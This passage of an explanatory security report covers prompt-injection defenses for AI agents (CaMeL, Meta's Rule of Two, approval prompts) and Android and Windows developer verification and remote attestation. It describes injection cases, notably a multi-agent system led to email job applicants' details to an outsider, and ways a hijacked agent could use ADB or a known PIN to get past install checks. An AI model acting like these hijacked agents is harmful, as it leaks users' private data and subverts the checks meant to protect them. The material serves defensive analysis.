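The same work suggests that much of the protection does not depend on those checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the user's task would contain, as the mailbox attack does. Separating planning from reading was generally enough to defeat these attacks. The policy checks matter for the other 47 combinations, where the plan already includes the kind of action the attacker wants, as in Bob's case. Even there, with the checks off, CaMeL resisted the attack in 138 of 141 runs using one of the models.

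The separation fails if the plan lets the data the agent reads decide what the agent does. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that could carry out almost any instruction in the file. Two attacks succeeded this way when the policy checks were off.

Other results are consistent with this. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL allowed none of the 629 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result in which CaMeL completed no tasks on another benchmark, AgentDyn, and attributes this to tasks that develop over several exchanges with the user.

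Operating a screen is similarly difficult because the plan has to allow for whatever might appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for this work averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo.

Better models may lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests ran without security policies, so they measure only the drop in success from separating planning from reading. They do not show whether stronger models also cope better with strict policies.

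Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an attacker's instruction. One agent fetched the records, and the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model therefore read the attacker's text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

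The remedy was to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the separate channels. The design keeps the attacker's text out of the instructions entirely, which is a better reason for confidence than the 0% result. That result is not strong evidence by itself, because GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks without any defense.

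Garby and colleagues found subtler leaks in CaMeL's labels. For instance, a program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged, and CaMeL does not label values the program leaves unchanged. They built their own agent on a language with machine-checked security properties. In 1,296 runs under attack, only two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot show whether a bill is genuine once the user has chosen to trust the file.

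### Meta's Rule of Two

Any of these systems could help enforce Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline for designing agents. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, the guideline limits an agent to two of three abilities in one session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision by a person or another reliable check.

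Meta based its rule partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of properties that makes data theft possible. The third property in Meta's rule also includes changing things, so the rule covers attacks that delete files or make payments. Meta applied the rule to a mail assistant, where each way of removing a property takes something different away from the user.

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Where the mailbox attack stops | Useful work lost |
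|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The hidden text never reaches the model | Help with mail from strangers |
| Private data | It has no access to the real inbox | The model has nothing valuable to forward | Help with the user's own mail |
| Free outside action | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after the user checks the draft | The message waits for approval | Unattended replies to new people |

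Only the last version is still useful as a mail assistant, and it leaves some risk. OpenAI notes that requiring approval before sending does not change the fact that the agent has read sensitive records, or stop it from disclosing them by another permitted route. A link in the summary is one such route.

An agent can also switch to a different pair of properties partway through a session. It might research a topic on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal files. This works only if nothing else connects the two stages or carries over to a later session. If the agent saves notes from a malicious page and trusts them in a later session, the attacker has bypassed the rule.

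### Writing rules that fit the task

A phone app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the necessary permissions just once. An agent gets a new task every time. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The ideal policy would let the agent open that page and write in the comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the ideal policy changes. By then the agent may already have read an attacker's text, so letting it help choose its new permissions is risky. Clearing its memory first is safe but discards useful work.

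Few people would write a new policy for every request, so users are likely to use broad ones. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorized it to commit the company to a contract.

Microsoft's website example has a similar gap. The policy protects the server's configuration, but the agent needs to change the site's source code, so a hijacked agent could plant malicious code there. OpenAI's answer for coding agents is to let them propose changes but not merge them into the main code, so that someone else can catch a malicious change before it goes live.

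Asking the user about every doubtful action avoids some of this rule-writing, but people tire of answering. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this problem, and Willison expects users who face constant prompts to start saying yes to everything. He mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Meta also lists blind confirmation as a way its rule can fail. None of them measured how often people approve a hijacked agent's requests, so the size of the problem is unknown, though it is probably not small.

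Approval prompts are more likely to work if they are rare and come before actions that are hard to reverse. They should show the actual recipient and content, because a hijacked agent could describe its request misleadingly. The agent must not be able to click the approval button, which is a good reason to keep its desktop separate from the user's.

A more optimistic argument is that agents could finally make fine-grained permissions practical. Most programs on a personal computer run with all of their user's rights, which is called ambient authority. In a capability system, a program instead receives specific permissions, such as the right to change one file. *Ambient Authority Won Because It Was Convenient* argues that capability systems lost because they were inconvenient, not because the design was worse, and that agents make them convenient enough to revive.

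An AI model can do the tedious work of drafting permissions. IronCurtain does this for a user's standing rules, and CaMeL's planning model does something similar for each task. An attacker cannot influence the draft as long as the model writing it receives only the user's words.

But those words are often vague. Christodorescu and colleagues still treat predicting the right policy from a request as an open research problem, and CaMeL's 18 out of 48 is an example of what happens when the rules are too strict. The optimistic argument is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it works for ordinary users.

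Some loss of flexibility seems unavoidable. Willison (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The paper's designs gain security by deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction is narrow because it limits what one agent can do during one job, while the owner can still install any program and run a different agent under different rules.

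### What containment leaves open

A boundary is only as trustworthy as the software that enforces it. Windows enforces MXC policies, so malicious software that has taken control of Windows could change them, or read the mail without going through the agent. A virtual machine makes it harder for an agent to break out, but it gives little protection against an attacker who already controls the computer it runs on.

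Containment also does little against fake agents. Someone who installs a convincing copy of a well-known mail assistant will give it access to the inbox, because the real assistant would need that access too. The container may keep the fake away from other files, but not from the mail, which is what its maker wanted. Knowing who made the program would help more than a tighter sandbox.

A scammer on the phone might also persuade a user to approve a payment or loosen a rule, and a system that takes its rules from the user will comply. A waiting period before a rule can be loosened, like the one-day delay on Android, would make such scams harder without giving any company a veto.

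The owner of a computer cannot prove to a bank, without outside help, that an agent is contained. When an agent logs in for a customer, the bank sees a valid login and a series of commands, which look the same whether the agent runs in a strict container or has full access to an infected computer. A report from the customer's computer that the agent is contained proves nothing, because a fake agent could send the same report. A bank that has to cover fraud losses therefore has a reason to demand proof about the device, or to accept only agents it recognizes, however carefully the customer has set the rules.

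## Allowing only software from verified developers

Developer verification defends against fake agents, which a container does little to stop. A criminal must either register an identity with the platform provider before distributing a fake or persuade each victim to override the rule.

### What a signature proves

Developer verification builds on code signing. The developer's tools compute a short digital fingerprint of a program and sign it with a private key, which only the developer should have. The phone or PC checks the signature with a matching public key, which comes with the program. The check fails if anyone has altered the program since it was signed.

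An Android signature reveals little about who the developer is. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias et al., 2020) explains that the vast majority of Android apps carry self-signed certificates, so no outside authority confirms whose key it is. Android accepts a new version of an app only if the same key signed the old one, which stops a stranger from replacing an installed banking app with a doctored version. But when someone installs the app for the first time, the phone has no old version to check against. A criminal can copy the bank's logo and even the app's internal name, then sign the copy with a new key, and the signature will be valid.

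### From registration to the check on the phone

Google's rule links an app's signing key to the developer's verified name. A full account costs $25, according to Google's *Understanding Android developer verification*, and requires a government identity document. An organization also needs a D-U-N-S number, a free business identifier that can take up to 28 days to obtain. The developer then registers each app's identifier and signing key with Google, as heise online's *F-Droid* explains. Developers on Google Play have faced identity checks since 2023, and Google registers most of their apps automatically.

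When someone installs an app, a system service called Android Developer Verifier checks whether a verified developer has registered it. If so, the installation proceeds as before. The service does not review the app's code. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025) compared the rule to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening.

The rule covers devices that run Android 7 or newer and are certified, meaning they have Google's services. According to TechSpot, more than 95% of Android devices outside China are certified. LineageOS, a version of Android without Google's services, does not include the verifier, as Holwerda (2026) reports in *LineageOS and Android’s upcoming developer verification*.

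On September 30, Google (2026) began checking installations in the first four countries, but only those from seven stores: its own, Samsung's, and those of the phone makers Honor, Oppo, Transsion, vivo and Xiaomi. The global rollout starts with the same seven stores in January 2027. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, it then extends over several months to every source, including websites and independent stores.

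### Ways around the check

People can still install apps from developers who have not fully registered. Each route suits a different situation.

| Route | What it requires | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limited distribution account | A free account, with no government identity document | 50 authorized devices |
| Installation from a computer with ADB | A computer, and some technical skill | Devices connected to that computer |
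| Advanced flow | A restart, a one-day wait and a final confirmation | The owner's own phone |
| Employer's app store | Approval by the employer's administrator | Devices that the employer manages |

Google originally capped limited accounts at 20 devices. With the advanced flow, the owner goes through the process once and can then allow apps from unverified developers for seven days or indefinitely. While the setting is on, each of these apps still brings up a warning, but the owner can tap to install it anyway.

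The routes differ in how well they would resist a hijacked agent. According to Google, the last step of the advanced flow accepts the phone's PIN in place of a fingerprint or face scan. An agent that knows the PIN might therefore be able to complete it. ADB, the most convenient route for programmers, is also the one a hijacked agent could most easily exploit. It has no waiting period, and if an owner has authorized a computer to install apps on their phone, a hijacked agent with full access to that computer could install them too.

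Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, objects that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update separately from the operating system. Google could therefore slow or remove this override on phones that people already own, though nothing suggests that it plans to.

### The Windows plan and what has shipped

Microsoft announced a similar default for PCs in February 2026. Its announcement, *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026), describes a future Windows that runs only "properly signed" apps, services and drivers by default. Users and administrators could override the block for specific apps, and the announcement mentions no waiting period.

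Microsoft has not shipped the restriction on apps. On November 17, it released a preview of Windows baseline protection, and it plans general availability for 2027. According to Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection*, the first version requires signatures on drivers, the programs that operate hardware, but not on ordinary apps. It also lets an app check whether a PC meets the baseline, a form of remote attestation. Microsoft says it will expand the criteria.

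Windows already has a stricter optional feature, Smart App Control, which lets an unsigned file load only if a Microsoft cloud service classifies it as trustworthy, according to text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026). It first observes how the owner uses the PC, then turns itself on if it seems unlikely to block the owner often. According to Windows Latest's *Smart App Control finally lets you turn it off* (2025), it had no "Run anyway" button and no exceptions for individual programs. An owner who needed one blocked program had to turn off the protection for all programs, and could turn it back on only by resetting or reinstalling Windows. Recent updates have removed the need to reinstall.

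Exceptions for single apps, as in Microsoft's February plan, are better for both security and autonomy than Android's advanced flow. The owner can run the program they need and keep the default for everything else. Android's advanced flow applies to all unregistered apps at once, so after turning it on, the owner gets only a warning before installing any of them.

The companies also differ in who confirms a developer's identity. On Android, Google keeps the only register of verified developers. Windows developers normally get signing certificates from one of several commercial authorities, so a developer refused by one can try another.

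### Fraud is the declared reason, not AI agents

Google's announcements do not mention AI agents. Their stated targets are fake apps, financial fraud and "repeat bad actors" who return with another harmful app after Google removes the first. To justify the delays in the advanced flow, Google cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion. Those figures cover scams in general, so they do not show how much money people lose through malicious apps.

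In its February announcement, Microsoft promises to make the behavior of apps and AI agents transparent, and it quotes an OpenAI employee who says that visibility and control matter more as agents become more capable. But the first problem it describes is ordinary apps that override settings or install extra software without consent.

Google announced its rule, the most extensive new restriction on software, in August 2025, when real attacks on agents were still very rare. That timing does not fit the prediction that agent hijacking will cause a lockdown. Agents could still become a reason to tighten such rules later, once the means to enforce them are in place. LineageOS takes a sensible middle position on Google's motives, accepting that the fraud is real but regarding tighter control over developers as a convenient side effect for Google.

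### Fifty times, ninety times

Google's main evidence concerns sideloading, or installing an app from outside the device's main app store. In August 2025, Frey reported "over 50 times more malware" from internet-sideloaded sources than on Google Play. By March 2026, Google reported over 90 times more from "sideloaded sources". The two reports describe the sources slightly differently, so the increase may not mean that sideloading became more dangerous.

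F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, objects that Google has not published the analysis behind the claim. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the claim compares the proportion of installations that are malicious, the proportion of apps that are malicious, or the number of malicious apps found. Malicious apps that nobody installs would raise the number found without harming anyone.

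Even on the most useful reading, a ratio does not give sideloading's share of the problem. Let *s* be the sideloaded share of all installations, and let *r* be how many times likelier a sideloaded installation is to be malicious. The sideloaded share of malicious installations is then

*rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*).

| Sideloaded share of all installations | Share of malicious installations if *r* = 50 | If *r* = 90 |
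|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 83% |
| 1% | 34% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 8% |

Sideloading could therefore be the main source of malicious installations or a minor one at the same ratio. Neither of Google's announcements gives *s*. According to Simons, Google has said that registered apps account for over 99% of installations, but those include many apps from outside Google Play.

Data from security companies are mixed. Lookout (2026) found malware in 3% of the apps it analyzed from outside Google Play and 0.03% of those from Google Play. This hundredfold difference makes Google's figure more believable, although Lookout counted apps, not installations. Zimperium (2024) traced 38.5% of malware detections to sideloaded apps, so most had no known link to sideloading. Both companies sell protection against mobile threats.

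### What 12 million phones showed

Kotzias and colleagues searched June to September 2019 records from 12 million Android devices for "unwanted" apps, a category that includes both malware and nuisances such as aggressive advertising. Between 10% and 24% of the devices had encountered at least one, depending on how strictly the researchers defined "unwanted".

| Source | Share of installations | Share of unwanted installations |
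|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% |
| Alternative app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% |
| Package installers, mostly manual installation | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| Software preinstalled by phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% |

These figures support both sides of the dispute. Manual installs were about 19 times as likely as Google Play installs to be unwanted, but Google Play was still the source of two-thirds of unwanted installations because people install so much from it. Counting each distinct app file once, instead of counting every installation, lowers the ratio for manual installs from 19 to 4. Google's unexplained "50 times" figure could change just as much with a different counting method.

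Preinstalled software did about as badly per installation as manually installed software. It comes from phone makers and carriers, whose identities are already known, so developer registration would not have helped.

The alternative stores also varied widely. The proportion of unwanted apps was 0.7% in Amazon's store, close to Google Play's 0.6%, but 11.7% in Huawei's. Whether a store checks its apps seems to matter more than whether Google runs it.

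The study has important limits. It is seven years old, its devices all belonged to customers of one security company, and it underrepresented Indonesia, one of the first four countries under Google's rule. Some people may also have knowingly installed apps that the researchers counted as unwanted. The study measures installations rather than harm, so an app that shows too many advertisements counts the same as one that empties a bank account. If sideloaded malware is disproportionately banking fraud, it would account for a larger share of the damage than of installations.

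Google's more recent totals do not show how many people malicious apps reached. In 2025, Google kept 1.75 million apps off Google Play for violating its policies, while its scanner found more than 27 million new malicious apps elsewhere. The Google Play figure covers all kinds of policy violations, and nobody could install those apps from the store. Android Authority's *If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem* (2026) argues that malware already on Google Play deserves more attention. The 2019 shares make that argument reasonable, but they do not reduce the risks of sideloading.

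### Singapore's pilot and the first four countries

Before developer verification, Google tried a narrower measure against the same kind of fraud. In a pilot in Singapore, Android's built-in scanner, Play Protect, automatically blocked apps downloaded through a browser or messaging app if they requested sensitive permissions that fraudsters often abuse. Google later extended the measure to 185 markets and 2.8 billion devices. In 2025 it blocked 266 million installation attempts involving 872,000 different apps.

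That is about one blocked attempt for every ten devices. The number of frauds prevented may be lower, because one person may try several times and some of the apps may have been harmless. Google's summary gives no figures for fraud in Singapore before and after the pilot.

The pilot also shows that a platform provider can act against fraudulent apps without requiring every developer's name. A hobbyist's weather app with no sensitive permissions would have passed. Google's best argument for registration is that it makes it harder for an offender to come back, whereas a scanner has to catch each new app. Google's experience with its Play store only partly supports this. In 2025, two years after introducing identity checks there, it banned more than 80,000 developer accounts that had tried to publish harmful apps. Criminals were evidently still getting accounts, although each ban forced them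 to get another.

The rule has not yet been tested on direct downloads from the internet, where Google says the danger is greatest. In its first two months in the first four countries, it covered only the seven participating stores. No malware or fraud figures from those countries appear to be public. A useful study would compare fraud losses before and after the rule reaches direct downloads, preferably alongside losses in similar countries where it does not yet cover them.

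### Fake agents, malicious skills and hijacked agents

For AI agents, developer verification helps most against impostors. Suppose a criminal offers a fake copy of a popular mail assistant on a website. If the criminal has not registered, the phone blocks the app by default, and the one-day wait keeps the criminal from talking a victim through the installation in a single call. If the criminal has registered, Google can block the account's other apps as soon as it identifies the fake. The criminal could register again with another person's identity document, but that takes more effort than generating a new key.

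Malicious add-ons are harder to catch. The ones that reached OpenClaw users were "skills", which people can download from a public registry. A skill is mostly written instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts attached. Android's check applies when someone installs an app, so it would not examine a skill that an approved agent downloads later. A Windows rule about signed programs would likewise not apply to a skill's written instructions.

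The skills registry could verify publishers itself. That would make it harder for a banned publisher to return under a new name, and it would not require the operating system to restrict anything else. Verification would not show whether a particular skill was safe, so someone would still have to review the skill's instructions or run the agent in a container that limited the damage.

Verifying developers does not stop attackers from hijacking a legitimate agent, such as Perplexity's Comet browser. An attacker who can control a trusted agent by sending an email does not need to distribute an app. Limiting what an agent can do therefore matters far more for prompt injection than verifying who developed it.

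### How harmful software gets a valid signature

A signature is also only as reliable as the process that produces it. A check on the developer's identity would not have flagged the malicious Cline update, because the update came from the real developer. It probably would not have flagged OpenClaw, the agent that the update installed, because OpenClaw was itself legitimate.

Sometimes the harmful code comes from a supplier. The most common malware family in Kotzias and colleagues' data, Necro, reached more than 680,000 devices. Researchers had found it inside popular apps on Google Play, including the document scanner CamScanner, whose developers said it came from another company's advertising component. CamScanner's developers had a known identity and a valid key, but these didn't protect the people who installed the app.

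Some signing keys are not secret. Android's open-source code includes default test keys that anyone can copy. Kotzias and colleagues found that developers of unwanted apps were using these keys, and that the keys were present on 1.83 million devices. Google's registry should help, since it can refuse to link such a key to any one developer.

The same study found that developers of unwanted apps spread their products across many accounts, so that losing one account left the others working. Identity checks make this harder, mainly because a gang has to find people whose documents it can use. A $25 fee is trivial to a gang that can take thousands of dollars from a single victim.

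Blocking a key used to sign malware can also harm innocent developers. Some online services generate apps for their customers and sign them all with the same key. If one customer produces malware, blocking the key would disable every other customer's apps too. AI services that build apps on request could create the same problem on a larger scale unless each customer has a separate key.

### Software an agent writes for its owner

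A coding agent can now write an Android app for someone who has never programmed, such as a medication tracker that fits an unusual schedule. Even if that person doesn't intend to share the app, they in effect become an unregistered developer once the agent builds it.

Google's exceptions handle this case fairly well. An agent on a PC can install the app through ADB. Someone who has only a phone can go through the advanced flow once and leave it on, or open a limited distribution account, which allows unlimited apps on up to 50 devices. The burden is a day's delay or some paperwork. But the owner has to discover these routes, and two of them involve settings that Google designed to discourage inexperienced users, who benefit most from an agent that writes software.

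The 99% figure does not reflect this drawback. Pogorelec says that the unregistered remainder is a small number "unless the app is yours". An app with one user will never be a noticeable share of all installations, even if that person depends on it every day. If agents make personal software common, the rule could affect millions of people while the percentage hardly changes.

Apple intervenes earlier than Google by restricting what apps can do. Its App Store rules have long restricted apps from downloading or running code that changes their functions, and in 2026 it applied restrictions to apps that generate code. Such apps conflict with Apple's review process because a reviewer can approve a fixed set of functions, but an app that writes other programs has no fixed set. Google's rule leaves more room for this kind of software because it depends on who made an app, not what it does. The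 owner of an Android app written by an agent needs a way past an identity check, whereas the maker of an iPhone app that generates code may have to remove features to satisfy Apple.

### F-Droid's objection and Google's concessions

F-Droid fits Google's registry badly because the person who wrote an app is often not the one who signed the copy that F-Droid distributes. TechSpot reports that F-Droid reviews each package for features that work against the user, publishes all the source code and signs each app with its own key. It hosts around 3,800 apps, compared with about 1.8 million on Google Play, according to heise online.

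Google's rule requires a registered developer for each app identifier. F-Droid says it cannot make volunteer authors register. It also refuses to register the app identifiers itself, because that would effectively take exclusive distribution rights to other people's apps. An author who has abandoned a project may never answer a request to register. TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree* reports F-Droid's warning that it could no longer deliver new versions or updates, which would include security fixes.

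F-Droid gives users a different reason to trust an app, because anyone can inspect its source code. Verifying the author's identity adds little to that. Yet a rule that requires verified developers treats F-Droid the same way as an anonymous download link in a text message.

Google has made concessions since August 2025, when it announced that all apps would need a registered developer and described no override. It added the advanced flow after hearing from experienced users, and later raised the limit for hobbyists' accounts from 20 devices to 50. It also published a guide for registering apps on open-source registries. New software tools let a store register apps on a developer's behalf with the developer's permission. This saves work for willing developers but doesn't help with apps whose developers refuse or have disappeared.

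F-Droid predicted in 2025 that the rule would end the project as people knew it, but in September 2026 the store was preparing its biggest update in a decade (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*). The rule has yet to reach independent stores, so F-Droid's survival does not yet show that the concessions are enough. Existing enthusiasts will probably complete the advanced flow. The greater risk is that new users will give up during the one-day wait, which would also weaken F-Droid as a competitor to Google Play.

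A more precise rule could let apps from a store that publishes its code and has a good safety record install normally, without requiring every author to register. Google would still decide which stores qualified, but the rule would interfere less with software that has given users little reason for concern.

Owners who want to avoid the registry entirely can install LineageOS, which has no verifier. Their bank's app may then refuse to run, because the bank can check what software the phone is running before letting them log in.

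## How remote attestation lets services refuse altered devices

Remote attestation lets a phone's hardware report which software it started, and the owner cannot edit the report. A bank's app can therefore refuse to run on LineageOS. Attestation could also help a customer prove to the bank that an agent is contained, since a hardware-signed report is much harder to fake than an ordinary message from the computer.

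### Measuring each start-up component

Modern PCs and servers have a small security chip, or an equivalent protected area in the main processor. As the computer starts, each program in the start-up sequence computes a hash of the next program before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the program changes. The chip combines this fingerprint, called a measurement, with the contents of a protected register:

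new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. Software can add measurements to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart resets it. A malicious program that starts late in the sequence therefore cannot erase the measurement the computer took just before running it.

Suppose the sequence has a bootloader, a kernel (the core of the operating system) and a set of drivers, with measurements *b*, *k* and *d*. If the register starts at 0, it passes through three values:

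*r*₁ = H(0 || *b*), *r*₂ = H(*r*₁ || *k*), *r*₃ = H(*r*₂ || *d*)

The final value depends on all three programs and their order. If the owner installs a different kernel, *k* changes, and so do *r*₂ and *r*₃. The owner would have to break the hash function to choose drivers that restore the old value of *r*₃.

A service can then check the computer:

1. The relying party sends a fresh random number.
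2. The chip signs that number together with the register values, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. A verifier checks the signature and compares the register values with an approved list.
4. The relying party decides whether to serve the device, restrict it or refuse it.

The random number stops an owner from replaying an old report, but the owner can still forward the request to a second, unaltered computer and pass off its report as coming from the altered one. Careful designs therefore include an encryption key in the signed report, so that only the computer that produced the report can read what the service sends next.

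Android phones use a shorter version of this process. The phone checks the operating system's signature as it starts, and the hardware later signs a report that includes a fingerprint of the key used to check that signature.

### An owner who changes one component

Suppose someone recompiles the kernel to fix a fault in their sound card. The computer works, and the chip still produces an accurate report with a valid signature. But *r*₃ is not on the approved list, so the service refuses the computer just as it would refuse one with malware in its kernel. A hash can show that software differs from the approved version, but not whether the difference is harmful.

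The owner cannot solve this by signing a report with their own key, because the verifier accepts only keys that a recognized company has certified. On Android that company is usually Google. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers not to fully trust a report unless its chain of certificates ends in Google's root key.

Under attestation, people can still run their own software, such as a modified kernel, but they may lose access to services like their bank's app if they do. Whoever writes the list of approved software can therefore influence what people install without controlling installation itself.

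### Google's Play Integrity

Play Integrity is Google's attestation service for Android apps. It replaced an older service, SafetyNet, which Google fully shut down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). An app requests a verdict, and its developer's server reads the answer and decides what to do. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three verdicts about the phone:

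| Verdict | What the phone needs |
|---|---|
| Basic | Physical Android hardware with an attestation key; the system may be altered |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's version of Android |
| Strong | Everything the device verdict needs, plus security updates from the past year |

Play Integrity blocks nobody, as Google says, because developers choose how to respond to its verdicts. A developer could, for example, ask for extra proof of identity from someone whose phone gets only the basic verdict. But the service makes some choices much easier than others. It returns the device verdict by default, while the basic and strong verdicts are optional and, on newer phones, available only if the user installed the app from Google Play. A developer who distributes an app elsewhere therefore learns only whether a newer phone has a Google-certified system.

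Consumer Rights Wiki lists several apps that refuse phones that fail remote attestation. In 2026, Volkswagen's app stopped letting owners control their cars from phones running GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android that comes without Google's services. Volkswagen's support staff replied that the app needs "certified Android standards". Users of the Android app for the European Union's Digital Identity Wallet reported that the same kind of check locked them out of their digital government documents. The plans for the EU's age-verification app also listed Play Integrity, Google's attestation service, along with Apple's equivalent, which prompted a public request titled *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*.

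GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* argues that these refusals protect Google's business rather than users. GrapheneOS says that it is more secure than the systems these apps accept, and that it fails only because it does not license Google's package of apps and services. Google's definitions partly support this argument. The device verdict has no rule about security updates, so a phone that has gone years without one can pass, while a fully updated GrapheneOS phone fails. Such phones are not rare, since Google estimated that strong responses would fall by about 14.5% when it added the one-year update rule to the strong verdict in May 2025.

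Certification has some security value. Google says a certified phone has passed hundreds of compatibility tests and shipped with its anti-malware software. A bank has good reason to worry about an unlocked bootloader, which makes it easier for someone to replace the operating system with one that spies on the banking app. LineageOS usually runs with the bootloader unlocked, while GrapheneOS locks it again under its own key, so a rule that treats the two alike is a poor measure of risk. Google reports how much faster the new verdicts are but gives no figure for the fraud they prevent.

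### Scanning a code to use a website

Google has also extended device checks to people who browse the web on a computer. According to PrivacySavvy's *Google's New reCAPTCHA QR System Locks Out Privacy-Focused Android Users*, the check became active in October 2025, before Google formally launched Cloud Fraud Defense on April 22, 2026. Google presented Cloud Fraud Defense as the successor to reCAPTCHA, its picture puzzles, and called it a "trust platform for the agentic web". When the system detects risky activity, it can show the visitor a QR code to scan with a phone.

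Doctorow argues in Pluralistic's *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* that the scheme will make it much easier for services to block people who use independent versions of Android. A post on GrapheneOS's forum, *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*, objects that people on any kind of computer would need a phone that Apple or Google approves.

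Google describes the phone check as an experimental preview and still offers visual and audio puzzles to anyone who cannot complete it. Its help page asks for an iPhone or an Android phone with a recent version of Google Play Services, and does not mention certification. If websites could drop the puzzles, or if Google added a certification requirement, someone with a Linux PC and a GrapheneOS phone could lose access to ordinary websites, as critics warn.

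The check may deter operators of large bot networks, since they would need real phones. It would do little against agent hijacking. A scan shows that someone with a suitable phone agreed to scan the code, and a user whose hijacked assistant seems to be doing its job would probably do so.

### One true-or-false answer for Windows PCs

Windows baseline protection, which Microsoft plans to release generally in 2027, would give PC apps a similar check. The first version has eight criteria. A PC must have a security processor and Secure Boot, which stops malicious software from loading at start-up. It must isolate critical processes using hardware virtualization and keep malicious code out of protected parts of Windows. Its drivers must be signed and meet Windows hardware standards. It must also block drivers with known flaws and protect against debugging tools that could bypass Windows security.

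Windows evaluates the criteria at start-up and returns "true" only if the PC meets all eight. An app can request only this result or a list of the unmet criteria. For higher-stakes uses, it can request a hardware-backed attestation token, which the app's developer checks on its own servers. Malware on the PC could fake a local "true" much more easily than a token.

TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) reports that Adobe, Battle.net, 1Password and the exam-software company Schoolyear are testing the feature. None has announced plans to lock out PCs that fail. Those PCs would include many whose owners turned off Secure Boot to install Linux alongside Windows, as well as gaming PCs whose owners followed Microsoft's 2022 advice to turn off memory integrity for better performance.

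Most of these owners could turn the missing protections back on, some with a single button in Windows settings. Someone who needs an unsigned driver for old laboratory equipment would lose the use of that equipment by doing so. A Linux user could not pass at all, because the check covers only Windows. TechSpot points out that developers previously had to build their own checks, such as the one in the game Battlefield 6, and that a ready-made check will probably lead more of them to check devices.

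The criteria improve security, including for agents, because a malicious driver could disable the containers that limit what agents can do. A "true" result is good evidence that the software enforcing those limits was unaltered when it started.

### What a passing device leaves unknown

Attestation proves that approved software started on genuine hardware, but not that an agent is following its user. A malicious message may hijack an email assistant hours after the computer starts, without altering the operating system or the assistant's program files. The measurements stay the same, so the PC still passes attestation even if the assistant then forwards a month of internal mail.

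A passing result could help the attacker. Google suggests that developers might simplify identity checks for people with more trusted devices. A hijacked agent on such a device would then face simpler identity checks than one on an unknown device.

Play Integrity has an optional signal called app access risk, which warns developers about other apps that could capture or control the screen. A bank could use it to detect that a screen-operating agent might be present, but the signal doesn't show whether the agent is paying its owner's rent or sending money to an attacker.

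### Attesting the agent itself

Researchers have also tried to attest the agent instead of the device. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) presents a system for organizations whose agents send each other requests. Each organization issues certificates to its own agents and records the model, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) it has approved for each one. In the released software, an agent sends a signed report of its current setup with each request, and the receiving organization compares the report with the approved record.

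Nguyen and Husain tested the approach in a simulation with five AI models, using five wordings of each attack and three repetitions. They added the defenses one at a time, so readers can see what attestation contributed.

| Attack | Stopped without defenses | Stopped with attestation added |
|---|---|---|
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% |
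| An attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |

The prompt-injection result is expected from the design, because the measurements do not cover the data an agent reads. The models tested were older and weaker than those of late 2026, so the 51% figure is weak evidence of how well current models resist injection. But a better model would not make attestation more useful against injection.

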